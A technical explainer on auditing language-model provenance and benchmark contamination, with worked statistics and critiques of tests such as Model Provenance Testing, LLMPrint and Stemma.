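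Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 6.9% of MMLU. Its MMLU score was 86.9%, or 80.6% with every reproduced question marked wrong, so those questions contributed at most 6.4 points. None of the four models tested reproduced a complete HellaSwag or PIQA item, but they may have learned from those items without being able to recite them.

Two models may recite the same text without sharing an origin. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and Baidu's model both reproduced the same programming problem, including the misspelling "examble", but both could have learned it from copies of the same public file.

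### Changing the questions

Rewording the questions is a simple check for memorised text. A should reword a sample of MMLU questions without changing the answers, run the suspect and the base on both versions, and compare how much each model's score drops. A needs the base's result because rewording can make a question harder for any model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 familiar programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after slight changes to their requirements or starting code, though some of that fall could have come from the changes making the tasks harder.

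Mistakes in the new questions or the scoring code can also produce a convincing result. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five kinds of hidden error in one such audit, including one that the researchers introduced while fixing another. A person should check a sample of the reworded questions and their answer keys.

Reordering the options is even easier. A model that has memorised "the answer is C" will score lower when the correct option moves to A, but one that has memorised the option's text may not. This check works only with lettered scoring, because a cloze prompt never lists the options.

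A tester can also hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces the original wording has probably seen the question. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) screened models with this kind of check and treated an overlap score above 0.4 as contamination. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.41 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.07. The Qwen score is too close to the threshold to count for much by itself.

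That study also deliberately contaminated models. In the milder version, the researchers mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained for one pass. A can calibrate its checks by doing the same to a copy of its own base. If a check can't detect the contamination in that copy, a clean result for the suspect is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the benchmark.

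### Fresh benchmarks and open-ended tasks

Questions published after B finished training can't have been in its data, but B can still benefit from having practised the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on GPQA and MuSR, two benchmarks that others had recommended as uncontaminated. Newer models scored about 1.5 points higher than older ones on each, and the lead disappeared when both groups were given the same practice.

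New questions written to the same pattern as an old benchmark may also fail to reveal contamination, because training on the old questions can raise scores on the new ones. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on half the questions helped just as much on the other half. Rewording the old questions can fail too, because B's data may already contain the same problems in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on such equivalents in Olmo 3's training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, so B could have contaminated its model this way without knowing it.

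They recommend reporting, alongside the main benchmark, a different one from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. For A, a good choice would test similar knowledge in a different format. Open-ended tasks such as writing code, summarising or solving maths problems are also useful, because the models of Zhou and colleagues lost most on them. A should still read the answers to check that a lower score doesn't just reflect a change of style or format.

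### Why statistical tests can't settle it

Several statistical tests are meant to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark from the probabilities it gives to the benchmark's text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

*LLM Dataset Inference* tests whether a benchmark's text is more familiar to the model than similar text it has never seen. The test did well when both sets of text came from the same source, but benchmark splits can differ in style or difficulty. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on MMLU's training questions. It also failed to detect training on a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models tested.

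*Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* uses another language model, the generator, to write the comparison text. With 2,000 texts per dataset, about the size of a benchmark, the generated text was too easy to tell from the real text, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. When the generator was trained on almost all of each dataset, which was much larger than 2,000 texts, 23 of 32 were correct.

The third test, CoDeC, comes from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It relies on the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict the next one, while an example from a memorised dataset may not. The score is the share of items that the model predicts less well with an example in front:

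$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\ell(x_i\mid c_i)<\ell(x_i)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in item $x_i$, and $c_i$ is another item from the same dataset. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A dataset that scores above 0.8 counts as contaminated, and one that scores below 0.6 counts as clean.

Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC gave nearly the same score to data a model had trained on and unseen data from the same source. They consider CoDeC more useful for comparing many models on one dataset and looking for outliers. A could compare the suspect with its base and with control models of the same size, since CoDeC scores fell as model size increased in OLMo 2. A much higher score for the suspect would be a reason to run the other checks, but not enough to accuse B of contamination.

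### A suspect that is level on MMLU

Suppose the base and the suspect both score 65% on lettered MMLU, but the suspect averages ten points less on a group of written tasks published after its release. The benchmark drop is zero. A has ruled out cut-off replies and unreadable answers as causes of the ten-point loss, and runs three more comparisons:

| Test | Base | Suspect | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
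| 1,000 reworded MMLU questions, lettered | 64% | 63% | 1 point |
| Original MMLU, cloze scoring | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| Original MMLU, lettered, after equal practice | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

Rewording lowered the base's score by one point and the suspect's by two, assuming both also scored 65% on the original versions of those 1,000 questions. The standard error of each model-to-model difference is about 1.5 points, so the standard error of the gap between two such differences is roughly $\sqrt{2}\times1.5$, or 2.1 points. The one-point gap here is well within that error, so A has no evidence that the suspect memorised the wording.

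The other two rows suggest that the suspect had been trained to answer by letter. When the base was given the same training, or when neither model had to choose a letter, the suspect scored six or seven points lower than the base. Those gaps are closer to the ten-point gap on the new tasks than to the original result, which showed no gap.

If the suspect had scored 55% on the reworded questions, memorisation would have been the likely explanation. If it had stayed level with the base in all three rows, it would probably have kept its MMLU knowledge and lost some other ability, as the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model did when legal training damaged its multilingual performance.

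In this example, A should treat a "no match" result as it would for a suspect that had lost six to ten points. A should also be careful with any provenance test that uses MMLU questions as prompts, because B may have trained the suspect on very similar questions.

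## Testing origin from a model's outputs

Three recent provenance tests need only text generated by the suspect model, so company A can run them even if startup B offers its model only as an online service. One compares how models choose the next word of an unfinished sentence, another which of two arbitrary words they prefer, and the third their wrong answers to exam questions. Post-training can disturb all three in different ways.

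### Agreement on the next word

Model Provenance Testing, which Nikolić and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses up to a few thousand unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The tester gives each sentence to each model and records only the first token of the continuation. If a model samples its output, the tester repeats the prompt and takes the most frequent first token. Sentences like "To be or not to" are useless because nearly every model continues them the same way.

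The agreement $a$ between a base $f$ and a suspect $g$ is the share of the $T$ prompts on which they produce the same token:

$$a=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right]$$

Among the small pretrained models in the study, pairs agreed on 33% of prompts on average. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64%. The base therefore has to beat every control model by more than luck would explain. If $a_i$ is the suspect's agreement with one control, a z-test compares the two shares:

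$$z=\frac{a-a_i}{\sqrt{2\,\bar a\,(1-\bar a)/T}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of $a$ and $a_i$. Each z corresponds to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the base were no closer to the suspect than the control is. At z = 1.64, the p-value is 5%.

Comparing the base with many controls makes it more likely that some comparison will pass by luck, so the test applies the Holm correction. It sorts the p-values from $n$ controls and requires the smallest to be at most $0.05/n$, the next at most $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The verdict is "true" only if every comparison passes. The outcome usually depends on the closest control, since it produces the largest p-value.

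### A match that sinks to the level of the controls

Suppose A uses 3,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees with the suspect on 30% of them. The verdict then depends on how much of the base's behaviour the suspect has kept:

| Agreement between base and suspect | Lead over the closest control | z | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15 points | 12.0 | Practically zero | True |
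| 32% | 2 points | 1.7 | 4.7% | True, barely |
| 31% | 1 point | 0.8 | 20% | False |
| 29% | −1 point | −0.8 | 80% | False |

The table assumes that the other controls are clearly further from the suspect. If ten controls each agreed with the suspect on 30% of prompts, the Holm correction would raise the pass mark from 32% to about 33%.

All four suspects could come from A's base. The one at 31% would then fail the test because post-training has lowered its agreement to within sampling error of an unrelated model's. Nikolić and colleagues explain that "false" can mean either that there is no unusual similarity or that the test had too little power to detect it. A should therefore keep the numbers as well as the verdict. In the 31% case, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points, which is consistent with both an unrelated model and a heavily altered copy.

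A rough model shows how far a suspect has to drift before it fails. Suppose it still makes the base's own choice on a share $k$ of prompts, and on the rest agrees with the base no more often than with anyone else. If strangers agree on a share $u$ of prompts, then

$$a=k+(1-k)\,u,\qquad a-u=k\,(1-u)$$

If $u$ is 30%, the suspect that scored 45% has kept about 21% of the base's choices. Keeping only 3% would put a suspect two points above $u$, which is just enough to pass. By this estimate, a suspect could lose nearly everything specific to its base and still match it.

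The test misses real models more often than that, and one likely reason is that post-training doesn't change a model's choices at random. Tuning a suspect on code, or on chat replies from another company's model, may move it towards one of the controls as well as away from its base. This would raise the pass mark while lowering the suspect's agreement with the base.

### Results on published models

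Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections from Hugging Face. BENCH-A has 100 derived models made from ten bases of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. BENCH-B has smaller models, with 57 bases, 383 known derivations and 148 models with no known relative in the set. They report *precision*, the share of "true" verdicts that name the right base, and *recall*, the true positive rate.

| Prompts | BENCH-A precision | BENCH-A recall | BENCH-B precision | BENCH-B recall |
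|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

At 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% on BENCH-A and 82% on BENCH-B, with precision of 90–95%. Using more prompts identifies more derived models, but it also lowers precision, because small resemblances between unrelated models become statistically significant. A significant z shows that a gap is not a sampling accident, but not that it comes from descent.

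These results are for a harder task than A's, because the test had to pick the right base from the whole collection. When the tester names one suspected base in advance, as A would, precision rises to nearly 100% and recall stays the same. But that trial mostly paired suspects with randomly chosen wrong bases. If B had trained a rival model from scratch on much the same data as A's model, it would be harder to show that it did not come from A's.

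The true base had the highest agreement with the suspect in 93% of cases on BENCH-A and 89% on BENCH-B. In the other 7% and 11%, another model agreed with the suspect more than its true base did. More prompts can't correct these misses, which make up about three fifths of all misses at 3,000 prompts. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran the test on BENCH-A with about 100,000 prompts in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* and again got a recall of 89%.

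The way BENCH-B was filtered and labelled probably makes the test look better on damaged suspects than it is. The researchers removed models whose outputs suggested poor training. When an uploader hadn't named a base model, they inferred it from the model's name, its description or the similarity of its weights. A heavily altered model with no named base was therefore unlikely to be counted as derived, so the test would rarely have been marked wrong for missing it.

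### Controls and prompt format

A control that itself descends from A's base can hide a real match, because it may agree with the suspect almost as often as the base does. The suspect then fails the test even if it hasn't drifted at all. The controls for BENCH-B included both Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B, which its developers made by further pretraining Qwen1.5, and the two agreed on 61% of prompts. To pass, a suspect built on that Qwen model would have had to agree with it more often than with Sailor.

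Too few controls cause the opposite error. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on BENCH-A and below 10% on BENCH-B, whose models are more varied. The choice of controls also matters, because an unrelated coding model can look close to A's coding base if all the controls are general chat models. Nikolić and colleagues advise choosing controls that match the base's language and purpose, after checking that none could be an ancestor of the suspect. A should also check that none descends from its own base.

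The chat template matters here as much as it does for benchmarks. A chat model may reply to an unfinished sentence as if it were a message, starting with "It" or "Sure", whereas the base would continue the sentence. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found that next-token agreement separated derived from unrelated models almost perfectly when every model received plain text, but no better than chance when pretrained bases received plain text and most suspects received their chat templates. If B's service applies a template that A can't remove, A should also use a template for the base and the controls, where they have one.

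### Picking up weaker traces

A tester can lower coincidental agreement by choosing prompts more carefully. In one version of Model Provenance Testing, the tester draws 64 candidate prompts at a time and keeps the one on which the known bases and controls differ most. Average agreement between the pretrained models in BENCH-B fell from 33% to 6%, and agreement between GPT-2 Large and Medium fell from 64% to 16%. With about 500 such prompts, precision and recall stayed in the same ranges as with 3,000 random ones, so the method saves queries but doesn't clearly help with suspects that the original test misses. The selected prompts also depend on one another, so the z-test's formal error rate no longer holds exactly.

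Qiu and colleagues argue that requiring the base to beat each control separately makes weak traces hard to detect. Their procedure instead measures each candidate's distance from the suspect relative to the pool's average, then tests whether the closest candidate is unusually close. If it is, the procedure adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats. On BENCH-A this raised recall from 89% to 92%, with 99% precision.

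The paper proves that, given enough prompts, the list will contain every true ancestor with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. But it defines true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. If a suspect has changed so much that an unrelated candidate is closer to it than its own base, the base no longer counts as a true ancestor, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that worries A most.

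They also tried a softer measure than exact matching, comparing the two next tokens with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. "Manuscript" and "document" then count as a near match instead of a miss. This raised recall on BENCH-A to 96%.

Comparing outputs by meaning rather than exact tokens helps most when several rounds of tuning separate the suspect from the base. In a sample of model families with three generations, a model agreed most with its immediate parent and less with its grandparent. Exact tokens gave clearer separation for parents, but meaning worked better for grandparents. If B started from somebody else's fine-tune of A's model, A's base is the grandparent. A can improve its chances by also testing the suspect against the best-known public derivatives of its base, since a match with one of those would trace the suspect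 back to A.

### Prompts that leave the base almost undecided

LLMPrint, which Hu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, uses prompts made for one particular base model. The tester picks 300 word pairs, such as "cat" and "dog". Both words in a pair come from the same category because randomly paired words tend to have probabilities too unequal to balance. Each prompt begins with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. A search program gradually replaces those tokens to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the prompt is from what the tester wants.

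The loss rewards two properties. One is *uniqueness*: the base should prefer "cat" to "dog", but only just. If $m$ is the natural logarithm of the probability of "cat" divided by that of "dog", this part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{unique}}=\ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right)+\alpha\,|m|$$

The logarithmic term shrinks as the base's preference for "cat" grows, while $\alpha|m|$ penalises a strong preference in either direction. At the paper's default setting, $\alpha=0.5$, the sum is lowest at $m=0$, an exact tie. Since the search can only swap whole tokens, it will rarely reach one, and the fingerprint records which option the base still prefers.

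The other property is *robustness*. This part of the loss penalises any prompt on which the remaining words have a higher total probability than "cat". It keeps the two words probable enough that a third word is less likely to overtake them after post-training.

The fingerprint is specific to the base because it uses prompts for which the base gives two words almost equal probability. Which word the base prefers then depends on small details of its weights that an unrelated model is unlikely to share. If a prompt made "cat" overwhelmingly likely, most other models would probably prefer "cat" too.

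A near-tie is also easy to reverse. If the base model gives "cat" 52.5% of the pair's combined probability and "dog" 47.5%, $m$ is 0.1, and post-training that lowers $m$ by 0.2 reverses the preference. At 95% to 5%, where $m$ is about 2.9, the same change would not reverse it. Hu and colleagues found that very small values of $\alpha$, which allow strong preferences, produced more false positives, and very large values produced more missed detections.

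Making the fingerprint is the expensive step, at about 60 hours on one graphics card for an 8-billion-parameter base. The tester then records the base's preference on each pair as a 1 or a 0, does the same for the suspect, and calculates the share of pairs on which they match. Thirteen control models show how often unrelated models match. If their average is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the threshold is

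$$\tau=\mu+1.64\,\sigma$$

About 5% of unrelated models would exceed this threshold if their scores followed a normal distribution. The estimate of $\sigma$ from thirteen models has a typical error of about a fifth, so a different set of controls could change the result for a suspect close to the threshold.

With black-box access, the tester runs each prompt 100 times and counts how often the reply begins with each word of the pair. If a suspect opens every reply with "Sure", both counts may be zero. The published rule records any tie, including 0–0, as a preference for the first word of the pair, which is normally the word the base prefers. A change in style could therefore create a false match rather than hide a real one. The tester should count the 0–0 ties and set those pairs aside for both the suspect and the controls.

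### How far a derived model must move to escape LLMPrint

Hu and colleagues measure the distance between fingerprints as the share of pairs on which a suspect's preference differs from the base's. The distance averaged 0.40 (standard deviation 0.16) for derived models and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.075) for unrelated models.

These figures give an estimate of the threshold if the unrelated models in the experiments stand in for the 13 controls, whose own distances the calculation would properly need. A suspect then fails if its distance is above 0.86 − 1.64 × 0.075, or about 0.73. For a fingerprint of 300 pairs:

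| | Pairs that differ from the base | Pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Average derived model | 121 | 179 |
| Estimated threshold | 220 | 80 |
| Average unrelated model | 257 | 43 |

The average derived model has lost 121 of the base's 300 preferences. It would have to lose about 100 more, or two standard deviations, before the test missed it. If the losses were normally distributed, the test would miss about 2% of derived models. With gray-box access, LLMPrint missed 3 to 10% of post-trained models, depending on the base, so either some had drifted unusually far or the 13 controls set a stricter threshold than the one used in this estimate.

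Suppose B's model matches on 75 pairs. The result is "no match", but only about one unrelated model in thirteen would match on that many. A would be wrong to treat this result the same as a "no match" from a suspect that matched on 40.

The unrelated models matched the base on only 14% of the pairs, which is surprisingly low. If each of them leaned towards one word or the other at random, they would match on about half. On most pairs, then, most of the unrelated models must lean towards the opposite word from the base, and it isn't clear why.

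If the same pattern holds for A's base, random damage alone shouldn't hide a derived model. Flipping its preferences at random would bring its matches down towards 50%, still well above the estimated threshold of 27%. The test would miss it only if it picked up the preferences that other models share. A quarter of the derived models matched on fewer than 47% of pairs, which looks no better than chance, so A has to compare a suspect's match rate with the controls' rather than with 50%.

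### Inherited mistakes

Stemma, the test by Zhang and colleagues, applies a method from manuscript studies to MMLU. Scholars have long worked out which manuscript was copied from which by comparing mistakes, because two copies with the same strange error probably share an ancestor, while copies with the correct word may have unrelated sources. The test is named after the family trees that these scholars draw.

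The tester starts with 3,000 MMLU questions and asks the base each one four times, rotating the options so that every option appears once under each letter. A question stays in the pool only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The base picks the same wrong option in at least three of the four orders.
- On average, the base rates that option at least as probable as the best alternative.
- An unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini by default, picks that option in at most one of the four orders.

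Rotating the options screens out answers that depend on a letter's position. Requiring a clear lead favours mistakes that a small change to the model won't flip, whereas LLMPrint favours near-ties. The test uses the unrelated model to remove wrong options that many models choose, along with questions whose official answer is wrong. It then ranks the remaining questions, favouring large leads and options that the unrelated model rarely picks, and keeps the top 40.

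The suspect answers the same 40 questions in the same four orders, for 160 replies in total. Its score is the share of those replies that repeat the base's mistake. The test needs probabilities only from the base, because a program reads the suspect's choice from its text. Building the fingerprint took about four and a half minutes on one graphics card, and checking a suspect took 38 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of choosing questions this way with Qwen2.5-7B as the base. They count a match when a suspect's preferred option, averaged over the four orders, is the same as the base's:

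| Suspect | Matches on 40 random questions | Matches on 40 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (derived) | 32 | 39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (unrelated) | 21 | 10 |

On random questions, the unrelated model matches more than half of the time, largely because both models answer many of the same questions correctly. On the selected questions, it matches on ten out of forty, the rate expected from random guessing. Using only one unrelated model as a filter is a weakness, because a mistake that Phi avoids may still be common among other models. Combining three such models improved the results slightly.

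Stemma produces a score but has no standard threshold, so A has to choose one by running the test on control models. Suppose the controls score between 20% and 35%, and A decides to call anything above 40% a match.

### A suspect that can no longer answer

Stemma needs a suspect that can still answer multiple-choice questions. A reply that the program can't read counts as a mismatch, so the score is

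$$\text{score}=r\times s$$

where $r$ is the share of readable replies and $s$ is the share of those that repeat the base's mistake. Suppose B's model still makes 90% of the base's mistakes whenever it gives a readable answer. If 65% of its replies are readable, it scores 59% and passes A's threshold. If only 40% are readable, it scores 36% and fails, although it has kept nearly all of the evidence. A should therefore record $r$ and $s$ separately.

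Stemma reduces this risk by trying six prompt wordings on 100 other questions before the test. It discards any wording that makes the suspect give the same letter more than 70% of the time, then uses the remaining one that produces the most readable answers. That may not be enough for a suspect that has learned to reason at length, because the test cuts every reply off after 16 tokens, when such a model might still be restating the question. A can raise the limit if it also does so for the controls.

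A suspect may also give readable answers that carry no information. If it always answers "A", the rotation makes it repeat the base's mistake in exactly one of every four replies, so it scores 25%, the same as guessing. Stemma therefore can't distinguish a derived model that has lost the ability to choose between options from an unrelated model that is guessing. Zhang and colleagues accept that Stemma may not work on weaker models for this reason. The problem also applies to a weak base, since a model that scores near chance on MMLU has few stable mistakes to pass on.

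A shouldn't repair the suspect by training it on the base's replies before the test, even though brief retraining of that kind can help diagnose a benchmark drop. The retraining could make the suspect's outputs more like the base's, and the test would then detect a similarity that A had created.

### A suspect that has learned the right answers

A benchmark drop and a Stemma score depend on almost entirely different questions, because forgetting affects questions the base model got right and Stemma uses only those the base got wrong. A suspect can lose fifteen points on MMLU and still make its inherited mistakes, as long as its answers are readable. The drop may still be a warning sign, because training heavy enough to make the model lose right answers has probably changed some of the wrong ones too.

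Backward transfer affects Stemma directly because post-training removes a piece of evidence each time it corrects one of the base's 40 chosen mistakes. A suspect could therefore fail the test because it has improved on MMLU. The clearest risk is training on MMLU's own questions, even by accident.

Suppose B's training corrected 28 of the 40 mistakes and left the other 12 in place in all four orders. The score would be 30%, below A's threshold, while the suspect might score higher than the base on MMLU. A can check for this by counting the suspect's correct answers on the 40 questions. If nearly all are correct, the low score is weak evidence of independence, because a strong model of any origin would do the same.

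Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing questions from several datasets or writing private ones, mainly to stop a developer from deliberately training a model to hide the evidence. Private questions would also protect against accidental contamination. They need to be hard enough that the base model makes mistakes and clear enough that it repeats the same mistakes each time. In the experiments, MMLU and MMLU-Pro worked better than two sets of common-sense questions when the tester could tolerate only a few false positives, so a private set should probably test factual knowledge.

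## Whether missed suspects are the degraded ones

Hu and colleagues argue that when LLMPrint misses a derived model, the main reason is damage to the model rather than a weakness in the test. If they are right, company A can use the suspect's benchmark drop to judge how far to trust a "no match" result. The result would be strong evidence of independence if the suspect had kept its scores, but weak evidence if it had lost fifteen points, as startup B's model did. If they are wrong, A could wrongly clear a derived model because it still does well on MMLU.

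### The number of misses

The experiments covered five bases and 463 post-trained models derived from them, which Hu and colleagues chose from Hugging Face by number of downloads. For each base, the models derived from the other four served as unrelated suspects. The paper gives detection rates, and the number of suspects turns these into counts:

| Base | Post-trained suspects | Detected, gray-box | Missed | Detected, black-box | Missed |
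|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 95.6% | 4 | 94.4% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 103 | 90.3% | 10 | 89.3% | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 95.8% | 2 | 93.8% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distill (1.5B) | 102 | 95.1% | 5 | 96.1% | 4 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 120 | 96.7% | 4 | 86.7% | 16 |
| All five | 463 | 94.6% | 25 | 91.6% | 39 |

The test wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the unrelated post-trained models for any base. These are good results, but they leave only 25 or 39 missed models to explain, and just two or three of those come from Qwen3-8B.

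### What the missed suspects had lost

Hu and colleagues compared the missed suspects with their bases on the three general benchmarks. The table shows the average drop in percentage points. For the last column, they took each suspect's largest drop on any of the three benchmarks and averaged those.

| Base | Access | Missed | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
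| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Gray-box | 10 | 19.6 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| | Black-box | 11 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gray-box | 4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| | Black-box | 5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gray-box | 2 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| | Black-box | 3 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distill | Gray-box | 5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| | Black-box | 4 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
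| SmolLM2-135M | Gray-box | 4 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| | Black-box | 16 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The Mistral models fit the claim well. They lost an average of 19.6 points on MMLU, far more than the published models that Harmon and colleagues tested usually lost.

The other bases fit this pattern less well. Mistral's ten suspects account for about two thirds of the MMLU points lost by the 25 suspects missed with gray-box access. Without them, the average MMLU drop among missed suspects is 7.0 points with gray-box access and 3.7 with black-box access. The five missed DeepSeek suspects lost an average of 4.5 points on MMLU and 1.0 on PIQA, which is unremarkable for derived models. Each suspect's largest drop on any benchmark averaged 5.3 points across the five, so at least one of them lost no more than that on any benchmark.

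The last column makes the damage look broader than it was. The 8.8 points for Qwen3-8B come entirely from MMLU, and its HellaSwag score barely changed. The figure for SmolLM2 comes from PIQA, and its small MMLU drop is uninformative because a model that size already scores too low to fall much.

One collapsed model can also account for most of the average loss in such small groups. If one of the four Llama suspects had lost 40 points on MMLU, the other three would have lost only about six each.

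The Qwen3 figures may contain an error. All three averages are unchanged after a third suspect was added to the original two. This could happen if the third suspect's drops almost exactly matched the average on every benchmark, but a copying mistake seems more likely.

### The missing comparison group

Hu and colleagues don't report benchmark drops for the suspects that LLMPrint detected. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether degraded models are harder to detect or just common among the models they collected.

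Suppose eight of the ten missed Mistral suspects had lost more than ten points on MMLU. What this implies depends on how many of the 93 detected suspects had lost as much:

| Badly degraded models among the 93 detected | Detection rate for badly degraded models | Detection rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 91 of 93 (98%) |
| 37 | 37 of 45 (82%) | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| 74 | 74 of 82 (90%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

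The published results fit all three rows. In the first, a "no match" on a badly degraded suspect would be nearly worthless. In the second, it would still be useful evidence, and in the third, the drop would make no difference. The third row is unlikely because few published models lose that much, but we can't choose between the first two without the missing scores.

The averages indicate that at least one of the four Llama models missed with gray-box access was detected with black-box access. Those four lost 57.6 MMLU points in total (4 × 14.4), while the five missed with black-box access lost 35 (5 × 7.0). If the five had included all four, the fifth would have had to score about 23 points above Llama-3-8B on MMLU. The last column implies that it would also have had to gain nearly 20 points on each of the other two benchmarks, which isn't credible.

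The black-box test must therefore have caught at least one suspect that the gray-box test missed, and the difference in the totals means that it almost certainly caught a badly degraded model. So a large drop in benchmark scores doesn't always hide a model's origin, even from a tester who sees only text.

### The same suspects under a different test

Changing the test doesn't change how damaged a suspect is. If one version of the test detects a suspect that another misses, damage can't be the whole explanation for the miss.

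For SmolLM2, LLMPrint's misses rose from 4 to 16 when Hu and colleagues replaced token probabilities with repeated sampling, so at least 12 of those 16 models were detectable with better access. Hu and colleagues also tested 121 post-trained models derived from GPT-OSS-20B, a larger base. LLMPrint missed none of them with gray-box access and 9 with black-box access.

The number of missed suspects also depends on the choice of words. When Hu and colleagues used only words that are single tokens for both Llama and Mistral, the number of missed Llama suspects with gray-box access fell from four to two, so at least two of the original four could be detected. The same change raised the number of missed Mistral suspects from ten to eleven. Pairing words at random, instead of choosing both from one category, raised the number of missed Llama suspects to eighteen.

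Quantised models are a further problem for the claim. Hu and colleagues say that missed suspects, both post-trained and quantised, tend to show large drops in benchmark scores, but their failure analysis describes only post-trained ones. By the same arithmetic as before, LLMPrint missed 16 of 230 quantised suspects (7.0%) with gray-box access and 26 (11.3%) with black-box access. These rates are higher than the 5.4% and 8.4% for post-trained suspects, even though careful quantisation usually lowers scores on these benchmarks by only a few points. Some of the quantised suspects may have used very few bits or been made from an already fine-tuned model, so their scores would be worth knowing.

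Whether a suspect is missed probably depends on both how damaged it is and how strong the test is. Nikolić and colleagues expect a suspect's agreement with its base to vary with how intensely it was fine-tuned and how far the new task is from the old one. Near the threshold, noise or a different set of prompts can change the result. The data support the claim that many of the suspects LLMPrint missed, above all the Mistral ones, had lost a lot of general accuracy. They don't establish that most degraded suspects escape, or that a suspect with intact scores would be caught.

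### Prompt format as a rival explanation

A derived model can also escape because the tester gives it a different kind of prompt from its base. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in the experiments that compare Stemma with other tests. They report each test's *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen related pair of models gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, with ties counting as half:

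$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_{\text{related}}>s_{\text{unrelated}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{related}}=s_{\text{unrelated}})$$

An AUC of 1 means the test ranks every related pair above every unrelated one, and an AUC of 0.5 means it does no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a score near 0.5.

The comparison used 56 published models, in seven families of eight models each, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. In the main experiment, each model received its recommended format, so pretrained models got plain text and nearly all the others got their chat templates. In a second experiment, every model got plain text.

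| Test | AUC, recommended formats | AUC, plain text for all | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives, recommended formats | Same, plain text for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 0.988 | 19.4% | 81.6% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 0.625 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 | 87.8% | 89.8% |

Model Provenance Testing, which compares next words, detected 80 of 98 pairs when the prompts were plain text, up from 19. The weights were the same in both experiments, so prompt format alone can cause many misses.

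The mix of models in the collection helps explain why the effect was so strong. Across the seven families, there were 49 related pairs with a pretrained base, and only 1 had plain text on both sides. Of the 336 unrelated pairs with a pretrained base, 48 did, mostly because they compared one pretrained model with another. Because a chat model may reply to a sentence instead of continuing it, the mismatch lowered agreement mainly for related pairs, and the test's AUC for pretrained bases was 0.461, slightly worse than chance.

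Using chat templates for both models didn't fully solve the problem. For bases that were already chat models, Model Provenance Testing reached an AUC of 0.722 with recommended formats and 0.991 with plain text. Testers should send plain text to both models for this test when they can, even if both are chat models.

### Why this doesn't settle LLMPrint's misses

Plain text helped LLMPrint much less, raising its AUC from 0.516 to 0.625, so format mismatch can't explain most of its poor performance in this comparison. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, report black-box AUCs of 0.959 to 0.994 for post-trained suspects.

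Part of the gap may come from a smaller fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and 200 search steps per prompt instead of 1,000, because they estimated that the full version would take more than 240 days of GPU time across their experiments. In the original paper, the gray-box detection rate for Llama-3-8B was still 91.1% with 200 steps, so fewer steps alone are unlikely to explain a result near chance. Cutting both the steps and the word pairs could lower detection more.

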